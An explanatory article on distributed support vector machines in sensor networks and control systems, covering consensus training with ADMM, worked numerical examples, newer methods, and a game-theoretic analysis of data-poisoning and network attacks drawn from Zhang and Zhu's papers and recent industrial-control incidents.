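# Distributed support vector machines under attack in sensor networks and control systems

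## How a network of sensors trains one classifier

A distributed support vector machine is a classifier that many sensors or computers, called nodes, train together, each using its own data. The nodes send the classifier's parameters to their neighbours in a network without sharing their data. When training ends, they all hold the same classifier. *Consensus-Based Distributed Support Vector Machines* (Forero, Cano and Giannakis, 2010) gave the method its usual form. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) and several companion papers studied how much damage an attacker can do by tampering with a few of the nodes.

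Such networks are common in control engineering. In a networked control system, sensors measure a physical process, controllers compute commands from the measurements, actuators carry out the commands, and a communication network links these parts. A classifier assigns a set of measurements one of two labels, for example "healthy" or "faulty" for a motor. An operator or a controller then acts on the label, perhaps by stopping the motor. *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017) lists motor fault detection, land-cover classification and gas prediction among the established uses with several sensors. Forero and colleagues describe cheap wireless sensors spread over an area to watch for a pollutant. Each sensor knows its position and the time, and decides locally whether the pollutant is present. A classifier that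 draws on the records of all the sensors should detect the pollutant better than one sensor using only its own.

### The support vector machine

Each training sample consists of a vector $x$ of $p$ measurements and a label $y$, which is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A linear classifier has one weight per measurement, collected in a vector $w$, and an intercept $b$. It computes the score $w^Tx+b$ and outputs the sign of the score. The points with score zero form the boundary between the classes.

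Usually many boundaries separate the same two groups of samples. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the most room on either side. The points with score $+1$ and those with score $-1$ lie at a distance of $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, and the strip between them is the margin, so a short vector $w$ means a wide margin. Real data seldom separate cleanly, however, and the SVM therefore lets samples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary at a price. The price is the hinge loss:

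$$[\,1-y(w^Tx+b)\,]_+ = \max\{0,\;1-y(w^Tx+b)\}.$$

The loss is zero for a sample that lies on the correct side and outside the margin. It lies between 0 and 1 for a sample on the correct side but inside the margin, and it exceeds 1 for a misclassified sample. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C_l\sum_n [\,1-y_n(w^Tx_n+b)\,]_+ ,$$

where the constant $C_l$ (the $l$ stands for learner) sets how much margin the SVM gives up to avoid a unit of loss.

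To see the effect of $C_l$, suppose that each sample is a single vibration reading, and that a healthy motor ($y=-1$) gave readings of 0 and 1 while a faulty one ($y=+1$) gave 2 and 5. With $C_l=10$, the minimum lies at $w=2$ and $b=-3$. The boundary is at 1.5, the margin runs from 1 to 2, no sample incurs any loss, and the objective equals 2. With $C_l=0.1$, the minimum moves to $w=0.4$ and $b=-1$. The boundary is now at 2.5 and the margin runs from 0 to 5. The healthy reading of 1 incurs a loss of 0.4 because it lies inside the margin, and the faulty reading of 2 incurs 1.2 because it is on the wrong side of the boundary. The objective is $0.08+0.1\times1.6=0.24$, whereas the narrow margin would still give 2. Which classifier is better in use depends on whether a reading of 2 is typical of faulty motors or a fluke, and four samples are too few to tell.

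Samples outside the margin on the correct side do not affect the boundary. With $C_l=10$, deleting the readings 0 and 5 would leave it unchanged. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the samples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side.

A trained classifier is judged by its risk, which is the share of samples it gets wrong in a test set that was not used for training. Forero and colleagues compute the risk as the average of $\tfrac12|y-\hat y|$ over the test set, where $\hat y$ is the predicted label, so that each error counts 1 and each correct answer 0. They also average over the nodes when these may still hold slightly different classifiers. The risk differs from the training objective, which also penalizes samples that are classified correctly but lie inside the margin.

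### Reasons not to pool the data

A network can train one classifier by sending every sample to a single computer, called a fusion centre, which minimises the objective. But for battery-operated sensors, the transmissions alone may use too much power. Underwater acoustic sensors, which might have to tell divers from submarines, have very little bandwidth. Hospitals that want a common diagnostic classifier may not be allowed to share their patient records. If the fusion centre breaks down, the whole system stops learning. Zhang and Zhu note in their 2017 paper that an attacker who controls the fusion centre can give false information to every sensor at once.

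Engineers have tried several alternatives to sending raw data. In one, a node passes its support vectors, which determine the SVM, to the next node, which adds them to its own data and trains again. Casey, Wang and Li (2026) point out in *Representative Learning for Distributed Support Vector Machines* that support vectors are themselves observations from the local data, and that there may be many of them. The method can therefore fail both to protect privacy and to save bandwidth. It also works best along a route that visits every node once, but such a route may not exist, and finding one is computationally hard.

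Forero and colleagues compared passing support vectors with their own method, which exchanges parameters, on a ring of 30 nodes with 20 samples each, the layout most favourable to passing support vectors. To reach a risk of 0.1159, the support-vector method transmitted 8,758 numbers on average, and the parameter method transmitted 1,260. Sending support vectors is still used where a server is available. In *Federated Quantum Kernel Learning for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate IoT Time-Series* (2025), each client trains a local SVM and sends its support vectors, their coefficients and its intercept to a central server, which sums the local classifiers.

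Other methods send parameters without explicitly requiring the nodes to agree. *A Consensus Algorithm for Linear Support Vector Machines* combines small local improvement steps with gossip, in which nodes repeatedly exchange information. In federated averaging, nodes train locally for some time and then average their parameters. Casey and colleagues warn that several local steps in a row can move the models in different directions when the nodes hold different kinds of data. Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, chose Forero and colleagues' procedure for their study of attacks because it restricts neither the network layout nor the type of data.

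### The consensus problem

Let the network have $V$ nodes. Node $v$ holds the samples $(x_{vn},y_{vn})$ for $n=1,\dots,N_v$, and $\mathcal B_v$ denotes the set of its neighbours. Each node has a copy of the classifier, $w_v$ and $b_v$. In the notation of Zhang and Zhu, the problem that the nodes solve together is

$$\min_{\{w_v,b_v\}}\ \tfrac12\sum_{v}\|w_v\|^2 + VC_l\sum_{v}\sum_{n=1}^{N_v}[\,1-y_{vn}(w_v^Tx_{vn}+b_v)\,]_+$$

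$$\text{subject to}\quad w_v=w_u,\quad b_v=b_u\quad\text{for every node } v \text{ and every } u\in\mathcal B_v .$$

The equations in the second line are the consensus constraints. Each involves only two neighbouring nodes, so the nodes can satisfy them by communicating only with their neighbours.

Suppose that the network is connected, meaning that a path of links leads from any node to any other. Take two arbitrary nodes $v$ and $u$, and a path $v=v_0,v_1,\dots,v_k=u$ between them. Consecutive nodes on the path are neighbours, so the constraints give $w_{v_0}=w_{v_1}=\dots=w_{v_k}$, and the same holds for the intercepts. Hence any two nodes hold the same classifier, and there is a single $w$ and a single $b$ for the whole network. With these in place of the local copies, the objective becomes

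$$V\Big(\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C_l\sum_{v}\sum_{n=1}^{N_v}[\,1-y_{vn}(w^Tx_{vn}+b)\,]_+\Big).$$

The positive factor $V$ does not change the minimizer, and the bracketed expression is the ordinary SVM objective with all the samples pooled in one place. Forero and colleagues state this as a lemma and prove it the same way.

If a ring, a star and a network with every possible link hold the same samples, they have the same exact solution and therefore the same risk on any test set, regardless of which node holds which sample. Removing a link matters only if it splits the network, in which case each part finds the SVM for its own data. The one exception is that, although the vector $w$ is always unique, some data sets allow a range of equally good intercepts, and the course of the training may then determine which one the nodes reach.

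In tests on handwritten digits with 25 nodes, Forero and colleagues raised the product $VC_l$ from 1 to 5 and saw almost no change in the error. They explain that this corresponds to raising $C_l$ in the pooled problem only from 0.04 to 0.20. Adding nodes while keeping the product fixed therefore lowers $C_l$ and changes the pooled problem. Casey and colleagues write the consensus problem with a plain constant $C$ where Zhang and Zhu have $VC_l$. By the substitution above, the solution to their version is the pooled SVM with the constant $C/V$.

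The lemma covers linear classifiers. For curved boundaries, the SVM maps the measurements into a space of many more dimensions, where the nodes would have to exchange very long messages to agree. Forero and colleagues instead make the nodes agree on the scores at a limited number of common points, though the classifiers can differ elsewhere. On a diabetes data set with five nodes, the average risk was 34.52% for nodes that trained alone, 28.92% for nodes that agreed at 300 points, and 24.40% for the pooled SVM.

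### The training procedure

The nodes solve the consensus problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an iterative procedure that replaces the strict constraints with a penalty on disagreement and a memory of past disagreement. Write $r_v=(w_v,b_v)$ for the parameters at node $v$. In each round, node $v$ looks for the vector $r=(w,b)$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+VC_l\sum_{n=1}^{N_v}[\,1-y_{vn}(w^Tx_{vn}+b)\,]_+ +2\alpha_v^Tr+\eta\sum_{u\in\mathcal B_v}\big\|r-\tfrac12(r_v^{(t)}+r_u^{(t)})\big\|^2 .$$

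The first two terms are the local SVM. The last term draws the new parameters towards the midpoint between the node's previous parameters and those of each neighbour, with a strength $\eta>0$ that the designer chooses. The vector $\alpha_v$ is the multiplier, a running total of the past differences between the node's parameters and those of its neighbours. If node $v$ has had a larger intercept than its neighbours for several rounds, the corresponding entry of $\alpha_v$ has grown and pushes the intercept down.

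In practice, the node solves an equivalent quadratic programme with one unknown, $\lambda_{vn}$, for each local sample. Let $X_v$ be the matrix whose rows are the samples with an extra 1 at the end, let $Y_v$ be the diagonal matrix of labels, and let $\Pi$ be the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero. Define

$$U_v=\Pi+2\eta|\mathcal B_v|I,\qquad f_v^{(t)}=2\alpha_v^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{u\in\mathcal B_v}\big(r_v^{(t)}+r_u^{(t)}\big).$$

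The multipliers start at zero, and one round then consists of four steps.

1. Each node solves its local quadratic programme, in which $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones:

$$\lambda_v^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{0\le\lambda\le VC_l}\ -\tfrac12\lambda^TY_vX_vU_v^{-1}X_v^TY_v\lambda+\big(\mathbf 1+Y_vX_vU_v^{-1}f_v^{(t)}\big)^T\lambda .$$

2. Each node computes its new parameters:

$$r_v^{(t+1)}=U_v^{-1}\big(X_v^TY_v\lambda_v^{(t+1)}-f_v^{(t)}\big).$$

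3. Each node broadcasts $r_v^{(t+1)}$ to its neighbours.

4. Each node updates its multiplier with the parameters that the nodes have just exchanged:

$$\alpha_v\;\leftarrow\;\alpha_v+\tfrac12\,\eta\sum_{u\in\mathcal B_v}(r_v-r_u).$$

The matrix $U_v$ is diagonal, so inverting it takes very little computation. The value $\lambda_{vn}$ measures how strongly a sample influences the local classifier. It is zero for samples outside the margin, and the upper bound $VC_l$ limits the influence of any single sample, including one that an attacker has altered. The node sends out only $r_v$, a list of $p+1$ numbers whose length does not depend on the number of samples. A neighbour uses that list without checking how the sender produced it.

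### Two nodes worked by hand

In a simple example, two linked nodes monitor a single measurement, $x$. Node A holds one faulty sample, $x=1$ with $y=+1$, and node B holds one healthy sample, $x=-1$ with $y=-1$. Let $C_l=1$, so that $VC_l=2$, and let $\eta=1$. The pooled SVM has $w=1$ and $b=0$, so its boundary is halfway between the samples. Neither node could find this boundary from its own sample. Node A alone would settle on $w=0$ and a positive intercept, and would label every reading as faulty.

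All quantities start at zero, so $f_v=0$. Each node has one neighbour, so $U_v$ has the diagonal entries $1+2=3$ and $2$. For node A, $Y_vX_v$ is $(1,1)$, and the quadratic programme is to maximise $-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac56\lambda^2+\lambda$, because $\tfrac13+\tfrac12=\tfrac56$. The maximum is at $\lambda=1.2$, within the bound of 2. The new parameters are $w=1.2/3=0.4$ and $b=1.2/2=0.6$. For node B, the same calculation with the sign of the intercept reversed gives $w=0.4$ and $b=-0.6$.

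The nodes now exchange these values. They have the same $w$, but their intercepts differ by 1.2, so node A adds $\tfrac12\times1.2=0.6$ to the intercept entry of its multiplier and node B subtracts 0.6 from its own. The classifiers are still poor. Node A's boundary is at $-1.5$, so it would classify node B's healthy sample as faulty.

In the second round, $f_v$ at node A is $(0,1.2)-(0.8,0)=(-0.8,1.2)$. The linear coefficient in the quadratic programme becomes $1-0.8/3+1.2/2=4/3$, and the maximum moves to $\lambda=1.6$. This gives $w=(1.6+0.8)/3=0.8$ and $b=(1.6-1.2)/2=0.2$. The boundary at node A is now at $-0.25$, so the node correctly classifies a sample it has never received. The table below continues the calculation.

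| Round | Node A: $w$, $b$ | Node B: $w$, $b$ | Node A's multiplier, intercept entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.400, −0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.800, −0.200 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 1.040, −0.040 | 1.040, 0.040 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 1.120, −0.120 | 1.120, 0.120 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 1.104, −0.104 | 1.104, 0.104 | 0.536 |
| 6 | 1.056, −0.056 | 1.056, 0.056 | 0.480 |
| Limit | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.500 |

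The parameters overshoot the solution and then return to it. When the disagreement vanishes, the multiplier settles at 0.5 for node A and −0.5 for node B instead of returning to zero. These values exactly offset the pull of each node's one-sided data. The multipliers sum to zero over the network in every round, because each difference $r_v-r_u$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This holds only as long as each node uses the same values as its neighbours.

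### How the network affects the speed

Forero and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the pooled solution for every $\eta>0$ and every connected network. The proof does not give a rate of convergence, so the evidence on speed comes from their simulations. In one, 30 nodes with ten samples each and about three neighbours on average had to separate two overlapping clouds of points, for which the lowest possible risk is 0.1103. The average risk soon fell below that of nodes training alone and approached that of the pooled SVM. A harder test used 25 nodes and images of the handwritten digits 2 and 9, with each node holding 472 images of only one digit. The average error still came close to the pooled result after a few rounds, although they note that one-sided data may require more rounds.

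The best value of $\eta$ depends on the network. If $\eta$ is very large, the nodes first agree on a poor classifier and then improve it only slowly. But on a ring of 25 nodes, where information has a long way to travel, a larger $\eta$ sped up training. The nodes never agree perfectly in finite time. In the digit test, the mean squared spread of the parameters across 25 nodes after 3,000 rounds was about $3\times10^{-7}$ with $\eta=1$ and about $3\times10^{-10}$ with $\eta=10$.

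The error need not fall steadily either. With both digits evenly spread over the nodes, it reached its minimum between 500 and 2,000 rounds and then rose slightly, within a range of 0.015 to 0.02. If training stops early, the error can therefore be slightly above or below that of the pooled SVM, by an amount that depends on the links. A comparison of two networks after a fixed number of rounds may reflect this difference, since their exact solutions are the same.

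The saving in communication depends on early stopping too. A message has $p+1$ numbers, as many as a raw sample with its label, so after $N_v$ rounds a node has sent as many numbers as its whole data set contains. In the digit test this happens at round 472, and a run of 3,000 rounds sends more than six times the volume of the data. These figures understate the communication a fusion centre would need, because raw data would often have to cross many links to reach it. In the ring simulation, by contrast, 1,260 transmitted numbers correspond to only 14 rounds.

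### Training methods since 2025

Recent work has kept the consensus constraints and changed the loss function, the assumptions about the links, or both. The hinge loss has a kink where a sample touches the edge of the margin, which slows gradient-based methods. *Efficient Distributed Learning over Decentralized Networks with Convoluted Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Qiao and Zhu, 2025) smooths this kink by averaging the loss over a small window of width $h$. It keeps ADMM and its multipliers but replaces the quadratic programme with a formula that a cheap sensor can evaluate directly.

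Using the smoothed loss, Chen and colleagues prove that the distance to the pooled solution shrinks at a geometric rate $\gamma^t$, which the 2010 analysis left open. Here $\gamma<1$ depends on the network's links and the data. Smoothing also shifts the target slightly, by an amount of order $h^2$. They also confirm for their version that, on a connected network, the consensus problem and the pooled problem have the same solution.

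A second group of methods uses no multipliers. In gradient tracking, each node keeps an estimate of the average gradient over the whole network. It updates the estimate by mixing it with its neighbours' estimates and adding the latest change in its own gradient, and then moves its parameters against the estimate. *Delay-Tolerant Augmented-Consensus-based Distributed Directed Optimization* (Doostmohammadian, Kasagatta Ramesh and Aghasi, 2025) applies this to networks with one-way links where messages arrive up to $\bar\tau$ steps late. It uses the smooth loss $\tfrac1\mu\log(1+e^{\mu z})$ with $z=1-y(w^Tx+b)$, which approaches the hinge loss as $\mu$ grows. Training still converges to the optimum, but delays slow it down. The paper's bound on how fast information mixes through the network allows for roughly $1+\bar\tau$ times as many steps. The proof extends to networks that are never connected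 at any one moment, as long as the links present over a fixed number of steps together connect all the nodes.

Links may also fail during training or carry only rounded numbers. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee (2025), in *Momentum-based Accelerated Algorithm for Distributed Optimization under Sector-Bound Nonlinearity*, prove convergence under both conditions, as long as the network stays connected. Their largest safe step size is proportional to the network's algebraic connectivity, which is small for sparse networks such as long rings and large for dense ones. Their SVM test was not very demanding, because six nodes in a ring shared 100 points and each node already held a random 75% of them. *Machine Learning and CPU (Central Processing Unit) Scheduling Co-Optimization over a Network* (2025) also proves convergence requiring only a connected network. It also reports that rounding on a logarithmic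 scale, which keeps more precision for small numbers, leaves a smaller gap to the optimum than uniform rounding.

Casey and colleagues depart furthest from the 2010 design. Each node sends one or more summaries of its data per class, instead of exchanging parameters over many rounds. Each summary gives the location and spread of a group of samples. The resulting classifier is close to the pooled SVM, with an error that grows with the diameter of the summarized groups. Nobody has yet repeated Zhang and Zhu's attack experiments on any of these newer methods, so what is known about tampering concerns the 2010 procedure, with the original hinge loss and fixed links.

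## What an attacker can change

An attacker might steal a distributed SVM's private data, use the system without permission or make its classifications wrong. Zhang and Zhu study only wrong classifications, which security engineers count as damage to a system's integrity. An attacker can cause them during training by changing the data, the training problem or the messages between nodes. After training, the attacker can change the readings that the classifier labels.

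### Training data and the training problem

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the readings that a node uses for training. Zhang and Zhu write the altered reading as $\hat x=x-\delta$, with the label $y$ unchanged. In label flipping, the attacker replaces $y$ with $-y$ and leaves $x$ alone. In both cases, the node still runs the training procedure as designed.

The four vibration readings used earlier were 0 and 1 from a healthy motor and 2 and 5 from a faulty one. With $C_l=10$, the boundary lies at 1.5. If the attacker raises the faulty reading of 2 to 4, so that $\delta=-2$, the boundary moves to 2.5. If the attacker instead flips the label of that reading, the readings labelled healthy are 0, 1 and 2, the only one labelled faulty is 5, and the boundary moves to 3.5. An attacker can choose how much to change a reading but can only flip a label. Zhang and Zhu cap the sum of the squared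 changes at a node with an attack budget, because the learner would detect very large changes.

The attacker can also leave the data intact and change what the node computes. Zhang and Zhu give the example of setting $C_l=0$. The objective then reduces to $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, which is minimized at $w=0$. Every input gets the score $b$, and therefore the same label, whatever the training data. In the training procedure, the upper bound $VC_l$ on each $\lambda_{vn}$ becomes zero, so no sample has any influence.

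That outcome requires the attacker to change $C_l$ at every node. If the attacker sets $C_l=0$ at only one node, the consensus problem loses that node's loss terms. The network then reaches the pooled SVM for the remaining nodes' samples, as if the attacker had erased that node's data. The damage depends on what only that node had observed. In the two-node example, setting $C_l=0$ at node A leaves only node B's healthy sample, so both nodes label every reading as healthy. Multiplying $C_l$ by ten at one node has the same effect as storing ten copies of each of its samples, which would amplify any poisoned data there.

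### Heaters and drifting sensors

An attacker can change a reading without touching the node's memory or program, for example by placing a heater beside a temperature sensor. The sensor correctly measures the air around it, but the classifier uses the reading as the temperature of the whole site, and for that purpose it is wrong. The formula $\hat x=x-\delta$ still applies, because it does not depend on how the difference $\delta$ arose. The heater poisons the data if the node trains on the reading, and is an attack at the time of use if the node only classifies it. Encryption does not help, because the reading is already wrong when the node encrypts it.

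An attacker can also change a reading directly. CNN's Sean Lyngaas reported in 2026 that hackers had accessed tank gauges serving US gas stations and in some cases changed the displayed readings, but not the fuel levels. A classifier that used these gauges would receive false data, as it would from the heated sensor.

French police have investigated a possible real case of the heater. On 15 April 2026, the temperature at the weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The betting site Polymarket used the station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and one trader made more than $21,000. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. Online forums suggested a hairdryer or a lighter, but NPR's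 *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) presents these only as guesses. In July, the French gambling regulator ANJ's notice *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) still said only that weather sensors "may have been hacked".

A sensor that slowly loses its calibration also stores $x-\delta$ instead of $x$, so one wrong record is not enough to tell an attack from drift. Several records may be enough, because drift does not normally depend on the label. If an ageing sensor reads 2 units too high, the healthy readings become 2 and 3, the faulty ones become 4 and 7, and a boundary at 3.5 still separates them. An attacker who also changes each reading by 2 units can raise the healthy readings to 2 and 3 and lower the faulty ones to 0 and 3, so that no boundary separates the classes.

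If all the sensors had the same constant error $c$, in training and in use, it would do no harm, because changing the intercept to $b-w^Tc$ would give every sample its old score, since $w^T(x+c)+b-w^Tc=w^Tx+b$. Drift at a single node does harm because the consensus constraints prevent that node from having its own intercept. An error that differs between healthy and faulty samples is a reason to suspect an attack, but it is not proof, because a sensor that cannot register high values also errs mainly on faulty motors. An attacker can also imitate drift, though this does less damage.

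### Messages, links and captured nodes

A false message is a parameter vector that the training procedure would not have produced from the sender's data and the messages it received. A node that follows the procedure on poisoned data therefore sends correct messages. Suppose that in the two-node example, the attacker changes node A's sample from 1 to 3 before training. Node A then correctly solves the quadratic programme to get $\lambda=1/3.5\approx0.286$, and in the first round it sends $w=0.286$ and $b=0.143$ instead of 0.4 and 0.6.

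An attacker who left the sample alone but controlled node A's transmitter could send the same two numbers as a false message. Node B could not tell from the message which attack had occurred, but the training would proceed differently. With the false message, node A would update its multiplier using its true parameters while node B used the false ones, so the two multipliers would no longer sum to zero.

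Zhang and Zhu consider three ways for an attacker to interfere with the network:

- In node capture, the attacker takes control of an existing node and can alter its data, its program and everything it sends.
- In a Sybil attack, the attacker adds nodes that pose as members of the network. If a node with two genuine neighbours accepts three such nodes, three of the five vectors it receives come from the attacker.
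- In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts the link between two honest nodes and passes altered parameters to each of them in the other's name.

Zhang and Zhu describe Sybil and man-in-the-middle attacks in almost the same words, but the two attacks differ in their diagrams and simulations. A Sybil node gives its victim an additional neighbour, whereas a man-in-the-middle attacker replaces an existing one. In the simulations, the Sybil node sends the victim a slightly altered copy of the victim's own parameters, because random numbers would be easy to detect.

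Digital signatures let a node detect changes made to messages on a link, and a list of admitted devices can keep Sybil nodes out. Neither measure stops a captured node, which has a valid key and a place on the list.

Work on defences often uses the more general notion of a Byzantine node, which may send anything, including different values to different neighbours. A captured node can do this. A node that follows the procedure on poisoned data is a weaker opponent, because it sends every neighbour the same vector and can send only what the procedure computes. A Byzantine node could send that vector too, so a defence that works against any one Byzantine node also works against one poisoned node, but a defence that works against one poisoned node may not work against a Byzantine node. When an attacker intercepts a link, the nodes at both ends are honest, but a designer who counts Byzantine nodes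 has to treat one of them as Byzantine.

### Attacks on a trained classifier

After training, the attacker can alter a reading before the node classifies it, change the label it outputs, or replace the stored parameters. Replacing $w$ and $b$ with $-w$ and $-b$ reverses every label. Altering a reading leaves the classifier intact. If the attacker lowers a motor's reading from 5 to 1, the node labels the motor healthy, but it classifies correctly again as soon as the attacker stops. Control engineers use the term false data injection for altering measurements on their way to a controller.

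Zhang and Zhu argue that attacks at the time of use could be disastrous for a central classifier but are weak against a distributed one, because the other nodes still classify correctly and a compromised node is easy to detect by its higher risk. Their simulations cover attacks on training and on the network, so they do not test this claim.

The argument fails for a node that is the only one observing its part of the plant. Suppose ten nodes each monitor one motor with a risk of 5%, and an attacker reverses every label at one of them. The average risk rises only to 14%, but the risk for the affected motor rises to 95%. The other nodes could label that motor correctly if they had its readings, but the nodes do not share data.

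Nodes with overlapping views help only if someone compares their readings. An analysis cited by NPR found that no other weather station in the area around Charles de Gaulle had recorded the spike. The trader still collected the winnings, because the bet depended on one station. Polymarket has since switched to a station at Le Bourget, so it still relies on a single source.

Detecting an attack by a rise in risk is also harder than Zhang and Zhu suggest. Calculating the risk requires the true labels, and in a running plant nobody knows these until someone inspects the motor. The attacker may also need to change very little. If a fault shows up in ten of 1,000 readings, hiding all ten raises the risk by at most one percentage point. Replaced parameters are easier to find, since all nodes should hold the same ones after training and can compare them without true labels. But a captured node could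 report the correct parameters while using others.

Damage from an attack during training can spread further than damage from an attack at the time of use. Poisoning a few nodes during training can affect all of them, because the nodes exchange messages as they train. Readings at the time of use do not enter these messages, so an attacker needs access to every node whose labels they want to change. If the nodes continue to train on the readings they classify, altered readings can also affect other nodes.

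### How intruders have reached field devices

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident response team, anyone on the internet could reach each site's remote-access login, which did not require a second authentication factor. Many controllers behind it still had default passwords. The attackers disabled controllers by installing corrupted software or deleting files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

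On the same day, an attacker stopped a steam turbine at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to a wind farm, where the attacker entered a grid operator's private mobile network through a cellular router. On that network, the attacker found one of the plant's controllers, which also had a default password, and used it to explore the plant's network for a week before switching other controllers to stop mode. Staff restored the plant quickly, and customers did not lose heat or power. The plant at first blamed a contractor's error because maintenance was under way.

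Zhang and Zhu suggested in 2017 that an attacker could move through a whole network along the connections between its nodes. The attacker in Poland did something similar, on a private network that allowed any device to connect to any other. CERT Polska recommends isolating such devices from one another where possible. The nodes of a distributed SVM cannot be fully isolated because neighbours have to exchange parameters, but an operator can block all other traffic between nodes.

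The attacks on the Polish farms were purely destructive. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) describes subtler attacks in the United States, in which intruders copied and then altered the programs of industrial controllers. At one site, the altered program kept its normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The intruders also disabled alarms and falsified operators' displays. The targets were ordinary controllers, but the same kind of access to a node of a distributed SVM would let an intruder change the node's training problem or messages.

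### What the attacker knows

Zhang and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the layout of the network. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They add that learning algorithms are often open source and that an attacker can obtain private information by capturing nodes. The assumption gives the worst case, because an attacker who knows everything can do whatever a less informed one could with the same access and budget.

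Assuming that an attacker knows every node's data goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows a cryptographic system's design to be public but keeps the key secret. In a distributed SVM, each node's data are also supposed to stay secret from the other nodes. An intruder at one node can read that node's data and the parameters its neighbours send, but not the neighbours' data.

Many real attackers know much less. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) reports that intruders manipulated the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, and warns that organisations may become "victims of opportunity" simply because their devices are exposed. The attacker at the Polish plant explored for a week and still tried to reach some motor drives through the wrong port. An operator who plans only for a fully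 informed attacker may therefore overestimate the likely damage.

Zhang and Zhu assume the attacker knows more than their modeled attacks require. In their formulas, the attacker calculates the change to a node's readings from that node's current $w_v$, the attack budget and a few constants. To choose which labels to flip, the attacker also needs the node's own samples. A captured node stores its parameters and samples, so the attacker does not need the other nodes' data. Knowing the network's layout helps the attacker choose which nodes to attack.

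A captured node could do more damage than Zhang and Zhu calculate for poisoned data. Their data-poisoning attacker knows everything but has to stay within the budget, whereas a Byzantine node can send parameters of any size.

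## Altered readings as a game between learner and attacker

Altering a node's readings harms some classifiers more than others, so the attacker's best alteration depends on what the network will learn. The learner, whoever designs and runs the training, has to choose a classifier without knowing which readings are false. Game theorists analyze such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. Zhang and Zhu modelled the poisoning of a distributed SVM this way in *Secure and Resilient Distributed Machine Learning Under Adversarial Environments* (2015) and revised the model in 2017 and 2018.

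### What each side optimises

The attacker controls $V_a$ of the $V$ nodes, which form the set $\mathcal V_a$. The other $V_l=V-V_a$ nodes form the set $\mathcal V_l$. At an attacked node, the reading $x_{vn}$ becomes $x_{vn}-\delta_{vn}$ and the label stays the same. In the 2018 version, the learner minimises

$$J=\tfrac12\sum_v\|w_v\|^2+V_lC_l\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_l}\sum_n[\,1-y_{vn}(w_v^Tx_{vn}+b_v)\,]_+ +V_aC_l\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_a}\sum_n[\,1-y_{vn}(w_v^T(x_{vn}-\delta_{vn})+b_v)\,]_+$$

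subject to the consensus constraints. This is the familiar training objective, with the altered readings in place of the true ones at the attacked nodes.

The attacker maximises the same quantity minus a cost:

$$J-C_a\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_a}\sum_n\|\delta_{vn}\|_0\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_n\|\delta_{vn}\|^2\le C_\delta\ \text{ at each attacked node.}$$

The $\ell_0$ norm $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries of $\delta$. The attacker therefore incurs a penalty of $C_a$ for each measurement changed, however large the change. In the spam data that Zhang and Zhu used in 2015, each sample has 57 measurements, so altering all of them in one sample incurs a penalty of $57\,C_a$. The attack budget $C_\delta$ limits the size of the changes. With $C_\delta=16$ and one measurement per sample, the attacker can move one reading by 4 units or four readings by 2 units each.

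### Why the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game

The game above is not zero-sum, because the attacker's cost is not a gain for the learner. This cost depends only on $\delta$, which the learner does not control, so subtracting it from the learner's objective as well changes the value of that objective but not which classifier is best against a given attack. Neither side's constraints depend on the other's choice.

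Zhang and Zhu can therefore give both sides the single objective $K$, equal to $J$ minus the attacker's cost, which the learner minimises and the attacker maximises. Writing $r$ for all the classifier parameters, a saddle point is a pair $(r^*,\delta^*)$ with

$$K(r^*,\delta)\le K(r^*,\delta^*)\le K(r,\delta^*)$$

for every permitted $r$ and $\delta$. The left inequality means that the attacker cannot do better against $r^*$, and the right one means that the learner cannot do better against $\delta^*$. These are exactly the conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the two games have the same equilibria. The learner's loss at the equilibrium is still $J$, which exceeds $K$ by whatever the attacker spent.

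### Reducing the attack to one term

The objective $K$ is awkward to work with, because the attacker chooses a separate vector for every sample and each vector sits inside a hinge loss. Zhang and Zhu replace these with one vector $\delta_v$ per attacked node and take it out of the hinge loss. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\{w_v,b_v\}}\max_{\{\delta_v\}}\ \tfrac12\sum_v\|w_v\|^2+VC_l\sum_v\sum_n[\,1-y_{vn}(w_v^Tx_{vn}+b_v)\,]_+ +\sum_{v\in\mathcal V_a}\big(V_aC_l\,w_v^T\delta_v-C_a\|\delta_v\|_0\big),$$

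with the consensus constraints as before and $\|\delta_v\|^2\le C_\delta$. The hinge losses now contain only the true readings. The attack enters through the term $V_aC_l\,w_v^T\delta_v$ and its cost.

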